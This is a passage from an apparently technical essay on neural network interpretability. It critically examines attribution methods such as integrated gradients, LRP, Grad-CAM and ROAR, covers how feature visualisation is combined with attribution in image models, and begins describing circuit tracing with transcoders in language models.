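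Averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients, so it isn't the only reasonable method. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over every possible order. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and these go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit and Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Later work has found other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

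The axioms don't determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is close to zero and the input carries no signal. In the small network, y is zero at (0, 1) as well as at (0, 0). Integrating from (0, 1) gives about +2.1 for x₁ and −3.1 for x₂, the opposite signs to those from (0, 0). A researcher can argue that (0, 0) better represents an input with no signal, but this is a judgement about what the inputs mean.

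### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, write the basic rule for a unit with a share R as

Rᵢ = R · wᵢxᵢ / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

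In the small network, the output of −1 first splits into +0.6 for h₁ and −1.6 for h₂. The weighted inputs to h₁ are 1 and 0.2, so its +0.6 splits into +0.5 for x₁ and +0.1 for x₂. The weighted inputs to h₂ are 1 and −0.2, so its −1.6 splits into −2 for x₁ and +0.4 for x₂. The totals are −1.5 for x₁ and +0.5 for x₂, the same as for integrated gradients from (0, 0).

However, the rule leaves out the constant −1 in h₁. Including it in the denominator makes h₁ pass +3 to x₁, +0.6 to x₂ and −3 to the constant. The totals for the two inputs become +1 and +1, matching gradient times input. The sign for x₁ therefore depends on whether the denominator includes the constant.

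LRP assumes that a unit's inputs share responsibility in proportion to their weighted values. Because it follows the layers, it also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always have the same output:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) both outputs are 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives attributions of +1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP gives the same attributions for the first network but +2 and −1 for the second. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom is meant to keep information about the architecture out of the attributions. That makes sense for someone who only cares about inputs and outputs, but it is less clearly desirable for someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer, since these two networks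 use different intermediate steps.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, produces a heatmap from a late layer of an image network, usually the last one whose channels still have positions. It gives each channel k a weight by averaging the gradient of the class logit over all Z positions, then adds up the weighted channels:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂(logit)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j) + …)

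Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). Suppose an ear channel has a weight of 0.2 and a grass channel has a weight of −0.1. A position where their activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on the map. A position where they are 0 and 5 gets −0.5, which the ReLU raises to zero. The program then stretches this coarse map over the photograph.

Grad-CAM assumes one weight suits a channel at every position. Its ReLU hides evidence against the class, and adding the channels hides which of them was responsible. If the small network's hidden units were two channels, each with a single position, their contributions of +0.6 and −1.6 would add to −1, and the map would show zero.

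### What hidden units add

Because integrated gradients is linear, the attributions in the small network can be separated according to the hidden unit they pass through.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | +0.5 | +0.1 | **+0.6** |
| Through h₂ | −2.0 | +0.4 | **−1.6** |
| **Total** | **−1.5** | **+0.5** | **−1.0** |

The first input raises y through one hidden unit and lowers it through the other, which a single attribution of −1.5 can't show. The attributions to the hidden units, +0.6 and −1.6, are easier to interpret because feature visualisation has already shown what activates each unit. The unit for "both inputs on" is weakly active and raises y, while the unit for "the first on without the second" is strongly active and lowers it.

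This description also gives better predictions. If x₂ rises to 1, h₁ becomes 1 and h₂ becomes 0, so the description correctly predicts that y will be 3. Extrapolating from the input attributions, where 0.2 of x₂ was credited with +0.5, would predict a y of only 1. Hidden units in real networks are rarely this simple, so the advantage depends on describing them accurately.

### Shifting every input

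Kindermans and colleagues tested whether attributions change when nothing relevant has changed. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical weights and gave identical answers.

The same shift in the small network turns (1, 0.2) into (0, −0.8) and changes the constant in h₁ from −1 to +1. The output is still −1 and the gradients are still 1 and 5, but gradient times input changes from +1 and +1 to 0 and −4. Integrated gradients also gives 0 and −4 if the baseline stays at (0, 0), because that point now represents both inputs fully on. If the baseline moves with the data to (−1, −1), the attributions stay at −1.5 and +0.5.

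For the digits, the heatmaps changed for gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. They stayed the same for plain gradients and for integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline. But a black baseline didn't solve the problem in general. When the researchers added a chequered pattern to every image and compensated for it in the same way, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps for every baseline they tried with integrated gradients. They also designed a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear.

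An input value of zero has no special meaning. It might be black, mid-grey or the average of the training images, depending on how the data was prepared. A published attribution is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the baseline input looks like.

Guided Backpropagation was one of the methods that passed this test. It computes a gradient but discards negative values each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Its heatmaps are unusually sharp and attractive.

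### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

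The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random, and still highlighted plausible parts of a digit when the labels had been shuffled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a trained network.

Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the original bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. Much of this resemblance comes from multiplying by the input. In an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so only the digit can receive a non-zero score, and the map looks like a digit whatever the gradients are. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution can therefore look convincing even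 when it contains little information about the network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so their maps can look similar even if the method depends on the network. They made new tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

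They accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to rank methods. This seems right, because pure noise would differ each time and so pass the test perfectly. Passing is therefore only a minimum requirement, and failing on one set of images is a reason to try a task with a known answer. Researchers still use the test in this limited way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier.

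### Removing pixels and training again

If an attribution method has found the important pixels, removing them should make the task harder. But a network may also fail because it has never seen a picture with holes in it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new network on the altered pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

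1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 50 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. (Hooker and colleagues trained five each time.)
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better attribution.

ResNet-50 classified 76.7 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.5 per cent. Without retraining, almost any choice of pixels would therefore have looked important.

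On three large collections of photographs, the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, was worse than a single map. Two variants, one that squares the values before averaging them and one that uses their variance, did much better than chance. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR, and remarked on this because the method satisfies axioms such as completeness.

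However, ROAR doesn't directly measure what the original network used. Suppose a network recognises spaniels by the left ear. If an attribution method correctly identifies the left ear and the researchers remove it from the images, a retrained network can learn to use the right ear. Its accuracy barely falls, so a correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and recommend removing pixels in stages to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

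A newer criticism concerns the shape of what is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated 2026) compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, neither of which used any information about a model. Networks retrained on pictures missing scattered pixels were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for pictures missing a single rectangle. Removing a rectangle destroys more information about the bird because the surrounding pixels can't fill in for it.

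Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score. Song and colleagues blurred maps from various methods without using the image or the network again, so the blurring couldn't have added information about the network. Even so, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, improved in 78 of 81. Earlier, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raised the possibility that Grad-CAM scored well partly because its maps were smooth. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its score rose to about the same level as Grad-CAM's.

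The blurring result makes it hard to trust a ranking between smooth and grainy maps. It does less to explain why plain gradient maps tied with random pixels, since scattered pixels are removed in both cases.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a bank's customer might want to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can be no better than guessing at such predictions.

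Suppose a network has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 0.8. Completeness then requires an attribution of +1. One such network's output might rise steadily through 0.8, while another's might reach 1.2 when the input is 0.7 and be falling when it is 0.8. Both get +1, but increasing the input slightly from 0.8 would raise the first network's output and lower the second's.

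The general theorem concerns a user who wants to distinguish between two possible behaviours of a model as one input, xⱼ, moves within a distance δ of its present value. It requires three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the attribution to one input depends only on that input's function and baseline.
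- The range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ lies inside a wider interval of possible values, and the baseline has some probability of falling inside the wider interval but outside the narrower range. If the baseline is a single image, its value for that input must therefore be more than δ away.
- For each of the two behaviours, the possible models include every function that follows this behaviour within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can meet this condition if the behaviours themselves are simple enough for them to represent.

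Under these conditions, any rule that distinguishes between the behaviours using only the attribution satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

These are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the first behaviour is the true one and when the second is. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

This result covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on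 images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which is a harsh test when the goal is to learn about larger features such as ears.

Plain gradients do have a guarantee for very small changes, because they measure the slope at the input itself. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the input many times and observe the output. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, n random trials within a distance δ will detect a sensitivity of size ε with a probability of at least

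1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect it 92 per cent of the time for a single input. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes an estimated 20,000 trials.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes a different limit for strongly correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can be stable only if it leaves some inputs unranked. This matters for a claim that one input is more important than another for a task, because retraining the model could reverse the order. It matters less for a claim about one particular network, because that claim doesn't have to hold for other networks.

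### Attribution between neighbouring layers

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* accepts that many attribution methods are unreliable, but argues that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the relationship between them is "essentially linear".

This is exactly true of the last step in the small network. Removing h₁ lowers y by 0.6 and removing h₂ raises it by 1.6, as expected from their attributions. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to this step either, because a weighted sum isn't flexible enough to meet its third condition.

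h₁ changes linearly with the inputs only until the ReLU sets it to zero. Gradient times input gives x₁ a contribution of +1 to h₁, but h₁ is only 0.2, so removing x₁ can lower it by at most 0.2. The linear estimate is correct for small changes to x₁ but five times too large for removing it.

Across several layers, the contribution measured can also depend on the order of the changes. Starting from (0, 0) in the small network, raising x₁ to 1 lowers y by 2, and then raising x₂ to 0.2 adds 1. If x₂ goes first, it contributes nothing, and x₁ then lowers y by 1. Every ReLU that switches on or off along the way can introduce another such difference. The Google team thought this didn't dominate the results. In their experience, attributions from high-level features to the output were much more consistent than attributions to pixels. They gave no measurements to support this, and they had already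 had to modify the gradients of one type of layer because those gradients were so noisy. Their view is plausible for units near the output, but it shouldn't be assumed for a unit a dozen layers back.

The argument is even weaker for language models, because some of their adjacent layers are connected by multiplication. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3. Activation times gradient gives each factor a contribution of 6, so the total is 12 although the product is 6. The edge weights in attribution graphs avoid some of this problem by treating certain factors as fixed for the prompt. To measure a unit's effect directly, researchers can remove it or use activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from another input. Both methods require another run of the network for each unit, so researchers often use attribution first to choose which units to test.

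## Combining the two methods on image models

A list of contributions such as "channel 412, +1.3; channel 97, +0.9" means little unless the reader knows what those channels respond to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) put a feature visualisation of each channel beside its number, using GoogLeNet and a photograph of a Labrador. The pictures make it easier to form a hypothesis about how a network reached an answer, but they also make wrong hypotheses look more convincing. Researchers have confirmed some hypotheses formed this way by changing an image or the network.

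### From one photograph to a short list of parts

A photograph of a dog is run through the network, and all the activations in one layer are recorded. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels gives 98,000 numbers. The Google team then optimised an image for each channel and paired it with that channel's activations. They called these pairings a semantic dictionary. For a position over the dog's ear, the dictionary might show images of a drooping ear, fur and a snout, sorted by how strongly each channel is active there.

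They preferred pictures to words because a word can lose detail, and a channel may detect something that has no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. They also scaled the picture at each position by the overall strength of the activations there, because otherwise a patch of wall with faint activations would look as important as the dog's face.

The dictionary shows what the network detected, but not which detections raised the Labrador score. The team estimated this by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the Labrador logit with respect to that activation. The table gives invented results for three channels' responses to a photograph of a dog beside a folded blanket.

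| Position | Floppy ear | Snout | Fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | **+3.0** |
| Body | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | **+1.0** |
| Blanket | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | **0** |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **+1.5** | **0** | **+4.0** |

There are too many results to read individually, about 98,000, so a display has to sum them. Summing across channels gives a heatmap of positions, like a saliency map for a hidden layer. Here the heatmap would be blank over the blanket, although the ear detector responded to the blanket's folds and raised the logit. Summing across positions gives one number per channel. That list would leave out fur, which affected the logit in all three places, and wouldn't show that part of the ear detector's contribution came from a blanket.

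The team calculated the heatmap for all 1,000 classes at once and used colours to show which classes each position favoured. To do this, they had to alter the gradients through GoogLeNet's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. If the activations are 5, 4.9, 1 and 0, the exact gradient gives all the credit to the 5, and a tiny change to the photograph could transfer it all to the 4.9. The team instead divided the credit in proportion to the activations, which gives 46, 45, 9 and 0 per cent. This makes the heatmap less noisy, but it no longer shows the network's exact gradient.

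The same calculation works between hidden layers, with a later channel's activation in place of the logit. In the team's display, a reader could select the floppy-ear channel and see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it most supported.

Even a few hundred channels are too many to examine one by one, so the team also grouped them using non-negative matrix factorisation. They arranged the layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two smaller matrices:

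A ≈ WH

W records how much of each group is present at each position, and H records how strongly each channel belongs to each group. Neither matrix can contain negative numbers, so groups can't cancel each other out. In the team's experience, this restriction made the groups more meaningful. With six groups, the 98,000 activations shrink to 6 × (196 + 500) = 4,176 numbers, and a reader only has to look at six pictures and six heatmaps.

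Grouping loses differences between channels that usually occur together. Suppose that a group combines an ear channel and a snout channel in a ratio of 2 to 1. Where the ear channel has an activation of 2 and the snout channel has none, the closest match is 0.8 of the group, which represents 1.6 of ear and 0.8 of snout. The display would suggest a snout that the network hadn't detected. The program also has to calculate new groups for each photograph.

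The groups depend on what the factorisation is designed to preserve. Those in the article reproduce the activations as closely as possible, so a large lawn could take up a whole group even if it had no effect on the Labrador logit. Factorising the attributions instead is better for finding out what caused the answer, and factorising the gradients is better for finding out what would change it. The team also proposed a way to make the groups in one layer fit those in the next, but weren't confident it was the best way.

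They called their displays speculative and had two main doubts. The first was whether a channel means the same thing in different photographs. They had checked this for GoogLeNet, using varied optimised images and real examples from across the range of activation, and found some channels with mixed meanings. They had picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the displays might work less well on other networks. Their second doubt was whether any existing attribution method could be trusted. They suggested that a display could show how much each contribution depends on the order in which inputs change.

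### Predictions from pictures and scores

An activation atlas applies the same combination to many photographs at once. A program collects the activations, arranges similar ones near each other on a flat map, and divides the map into a grid. It averages the activations in each cell and optimises an image to match the average. Attribution then labels each cell with the class whose logit those average activations most support (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). The atlas covers far more of the network's behaviour than one photograph does, but an average can hide differences between the examples in a cell.

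An earlier section described a test in which noodles fooled a network nearly half the time. The claim being tested came from the atlas for frying pans and woks. Much of that atlas was unsurprising. For example, OpenAI reports that frying pans looked squarish and woks rounder and deeper. OpenAI describes the reliance on noodles as the network using something that is correlated with the right answer but doesn't cause it.

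Other attacks that people designed from the atlases exploited detectors that the network used for more than one purpose, and succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time. These are successes for the method because a person worked out from the pictures what would fool the network. To measure the effect of noodles in particular, researchers would also have to paste in an unrelated object of the same size, since covering part of a photograph may cause some errors by itself.

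Researchers can also test a claim by editing the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and traps to collect a coin. They combined feature visualisation with attribution to the agent's value function, which estimates its future reward. They then edited the weights to make the agent blind to chosen hazards.

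If the analysis was correct, an agent blinded to one kind of hazard should fail more often because of that hazard and handle the others about as well as before. The researchers tested this by recording which hazards made the edited agents fail. *Understanding RL Vision* presents the results as quantitative support for the analysis, because nobody could have made the edits without it. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, since an edit that damaged the network generally would probably have increased failures of every kind.

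The game generates its levels automatically, and the researchers thought this variety was why the features were so clear. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise when to jump, but one trained on many has to recognise enemies. Their "diversity hypothesis" predicts that agents will become more interpretable as their training environments become more varied. As evidence, they measured how interpretability related to generalisation, meaning how well an agent performs on levels it hasn't seen. If the hypothesis holds more widely, models trained on many kinds of task should be easier to study, though a correlation in one game is only weak support for that.

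Koch, Langosco and colleagues later described a CoinRun agent that had learned to move right rather than seek the coin. This approach could easily miss that failure, because "move right" is an action and doesn't correspond to any simple feature on the screen that a researcher could visualise.

If a researcher moved the coin, the change in attribution to a coin feature might provide a clue, but it could be ambiguous. Suppose the feature's contribution to the value function, calculated as activation times gradient, falls from 1.5 to 0.6. The activation might have fallen from 3 to 1.2 while the gradient stayed at 0.5, which would suggest that the agent detects the coin less well in its new place. Or the gradient might have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 while the activation stayed at 3, which would suggest that the coin matters less to the agent's estimate. Reporting the activation and gradient separately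 avoids this ambiguity.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a separate heatmap for each hidden unit. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation by keeping only the share of the output that passes through a chosen unit, much as the previous section split the small network's attributions by hidden unit. For a photograph, this would give one heatmap for the floppy-ear channel and another for the fur channel.

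The method can also choose reference photographs by how much a channel contributed to a class, rather than by how active it was. For the ResNet-50 channel that responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, the photographs that activate it most show snow, but those where it contributes most to "husky" might show dogs indoors. The result is a claim about a specific channel, region and class, which someone can test by covering the region or removing the channel. But the method inherits the weaknesses of layer-wise relevance propagation, including the sign changes that can result from treating constants differently.

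### Exaggerating what is already in the photograph

An ordinary optimised image may look nothing like the photograph that someone wants to explain. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) therefore starts from the photograph and strengthens whatever in it activates the unit. The program searches for the image x that maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

Here a is the unit's activation, x₀ is the original photograph, f gives the activations of an early layer, and τ applies the same random crop and added noise to both images. The penalty keeps the new image's early-layer activations similar to the original's. When the researchers penalised differences between pixels instead, they got only faint patterns spread over the whole picture.

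The method can suggest why a network made a mistake. InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In an archery photograph that it labelled "chainsaw", the arrows' orange tips resembled a handle and their grey shafts resembled a blade.

However, accentuation can also add features that the network never detected. When the researchers accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana most inhibited, they produced something like a school bus. A photograph that already activates a unit as strongly as possible won't change at all. The size of the change is therefore no evidence of whether the feature was present.

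To deal with this, the researchers use an attribution map as a mask to hide changes in regions that contributed little to the unit's activation. They set the mask's scale using many photographs, because scaling each map separately would make its largest value equally bright whether it was 10 or 0.01, and the school bus might remain visible.

The researchers also compared activations in every layer, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for ordinary optimised images. The accentuated images resembled photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs resembled each other. This is a clear improvement over ordinary optimised images, but an explanation of one photograph shouldn't be too typical of its class. The images with the highest scores did not necessarily stay close to the original photograph's activations, and they activated routes through the network that other photographs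 activate.

A test with people gave weaker results. Participants saw an explanation of a photograph that strongly activated a unit but differed from the unit's top examples. They then chose which of two similar photographs would also strongly activate the unit. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuation, 55.9 per cent with top examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with the standard errors, which are about 5 percentage points on each average, twice the gap between accentuation and top examples. These figures support at most a small benefit on a difficult task.

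### Separating excitation from inhibition

A banana detector is useful only if it stays inactive when the network sees a duck's bill. Pictures that maximise its activation don't show how the network achieves this. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, looked for images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by its gradient, then added up the positive and negative results separately:

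E⁺ = sum of the positive contributions

E⁻ = sum of the negative contributions, with the minus signs removed

A bare wall might give a banana detector positive and negative contributions of 0, while a duck's bill might give it 6 of each. The detector would be inactive in both cases, but the duck's bill would activate it if there were no negative weights. The researchers optimise one image to exaggerate the positive contributions and another to exaggerate the negative ones. They also make a kind of atlas for a single unit by taking the 10,000 photographs with the largest contributions from a set of 100,000 and arranging them by the pattern of those contributions.

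Looking for the images that inhibit a unit most has two drawbacks. A ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so how far the value falls below zero has no effect on later layers. The images are also hard to relate to the unit's function. In an experiment on InceptionV1, people could predict a unit's most inhibiting images from its most exciting ones in the first layer, but not in later layers.

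The method relies on the contributions adding up to roughly the unit's value. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 class logits in several networks. The total correlated almost perfectly with the logit at most hidden layers, but poorly at the pixels. This somewhat supports the Google team's impression that attribution from high-level features is more consistent than attribution from pixels. But a correct total doesn't show that the individual contributions are right, because their errors can cancel.

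An image with large opposing contributions may also reveal nothing about how a network distinguishes bananas from bills. In toy networks that calculated the absolute values of six numbers, the researchers reduced the hidden layer from 12 neurons to as few as 6. Each input affected only its own output when there were 12 neurons, but with fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same photographs often produced large contributions to many different units. This is consistent with superposition, but could also happen if some photographs are busier than others.

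### From a picture to a permanent edit

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used both methods to choose a feature, then changed the network's weights to test it. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, using a dataset with ten classes. An optimised image shows what each learned feature responds to in general. A variant of Grad-CAM shows where the feature responds in a particular photograph, using the gradient of the feature's activation instead of the gradient of the class logit.

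To suppress a feature, the program changes each weight w between a neuron in that layer and a class:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c measures how much the neuron takes part in the feature, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a neuron with c = 0.5 loses all its effect on the class, while one with c = 0.1 keeps 80 per cent of its effect. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

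Flovik tried this on a picture containing a church and a golf ball, which the network had labelled "church". Suppressing the church feature changed the label to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the golf-ball feature. On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes.

A feature for towers was active on both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it reduced accuracy mainly on the pumps. Flovik suggests that the network can still recognise a church by its steeple or stained glass. Suppressing the feature also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, so the network had apparently learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chainsaw. Visualising the feature alone would not have revealed either effect.

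The church result is limited evidence for the value of the learned features, because Flovik's adaptation of ROME, an existing editing method, suppressed the class about equally well using a single example and none of them. Steering with the autoencoder's features while the network ran also worked about as well. Someone can therefore disable a class without understanding how the network recognises it, especially in the last layer, where each class has its own weights. The tower experiment is better evidence because it distinguishes between two classes that share a feature. The edits had more side effects in further experiments on a dataset with 100 classes.

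### Turning contributing neurons into words

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduced TEXTER, which uses attribution to choose what to visualise. TEXTER applies integrated gradients to find the six units that contributed most to an answer and optimises one image to activate all six. It then converts the network's representation of that image into CLIP's and picks the phrases whose CLIP representations are most similar. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, TEXTER produced "whisker spots", whereas an earlier method that used the whole photograph produced "cushions".

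The researchers first checked whether the optimised images retained what the network had used. ResNet-50 assigned 92 per cent of its images to the original class. A vision transformer did so for only 11 per cent when the researchers used its ordinary neurons, but for 99 per cent when they used features from a sparse autoencoder. However, an optimised image can be assigned to the right class without showing the evidence in the original photograph.

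Yamauchi and colleagues scored the phrases mainly by how well they matched the optimised images. TEXTER beat the earlier method with every network, but this comparison favours TEXTER because it also made the images. When the phrases were compared with the original photographs instead, the earlier method won with every network. Yamauchi and colleagues argue that this second comparison gives higher scores to phrases that describe the photograph rather than the network's reasons. That is fair, but it means neither comparison can show which method describes those reasons better.

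In a third, more direct test, another model located the part of the photograph that matched each phrase, and the researchers inserted those parts into a blank image. With ResNet-18, the average class score was 0.508 for TEXTER, 0.476 for the earlier method and 0.469 for random phrases. With the vision transformer, the scores were 0.405, 0.390 and 0.384. The regions that matched TEXTER's phrases were therefore modestly more influential.

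The phrases come from a list of about 130 per class. One language model writes 100 from the name of the class, and a second model writes 30 after seeing the photograph. A network may recognise fish by the fingers of the people holding them, but TEXTER can report this only if "fingers" is on the list. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the list can make explanations incomplete or biased, and that a phrase can fit an image without describing the evidence the network used.

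### How a combined display misleads

A clear picture can make an unreliable score seem more credible than it is. Suppose 80 per cent of a display's labels are accurate and 80 per cent of its contributions have the right sign. If the errors are independent, a label and its contribution are both right only 64 per cent of the time, but the picture looks equally clear in every case.

A unit's optimised image and its attribution score can also reflect different levels of activation. The image shows what activates the unit most, while the score depends on how active the unit is in the photograph being explained. For a photograph of a husky indoors, a display could put a picture of snow beside a large contribution from the channel that responds to both snow and dogs. A reader would probably conclude that the network had used snow, although there was none in the photograph. Photographs that activate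 the channel to a similar degree would illustrate its contribution better than the optimised image.

Showing only the largest contributors can also misrepresent the total. Suppose six channels each add 1 point to a logit and another 494 each subtract 0.01. The six displayed channels add up to +6, but all 500 add up to +1.06. Google's researchers recognised that a person would need hours to understand all the channels with small effects. A display could at least show the omitted channels' combined effect, so that readers know how much of the result the pictures leave unexplained.

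Inhibition is especially easy to miss. Grad-CAM removes negative values from its heatmap, non-negative factorisation can't represent one group cancelling another, and a list of the top contributors usually includes only positive ones. A network may output "Labrador" mainly because some unit lowered the score for "beagle", and none of these displays will show that unit if they explain only the Labrador logit. Attributing the difference between the two logits would show the unit, along with the evidence for "beagle" that it outweighed.

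## Tracing a computation in a language model

The displays for image models pair a picture of each channel with its contribution to the answer. For language models, researchers use written labels instead of pictures and a graph of contributions instead of a heatmap. They need the graph because a language model can compute an intermediate fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might first compute "Texas", and scores for the words of the prompt wouldn't reveal that step.

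*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method that later work has built on. The team developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was the company's lightweight commercial model at the time.

### Replacing neurons with readable features

A language model has two main kinds of layer. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token separately. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both kinds read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

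The first step is to train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it receives, so it can show what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

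a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP output. E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU leaves its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against a penalty for active features. This penalty levels off for strong activations, so it mostly discourages using many features at once.

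The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale, compared with 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model.

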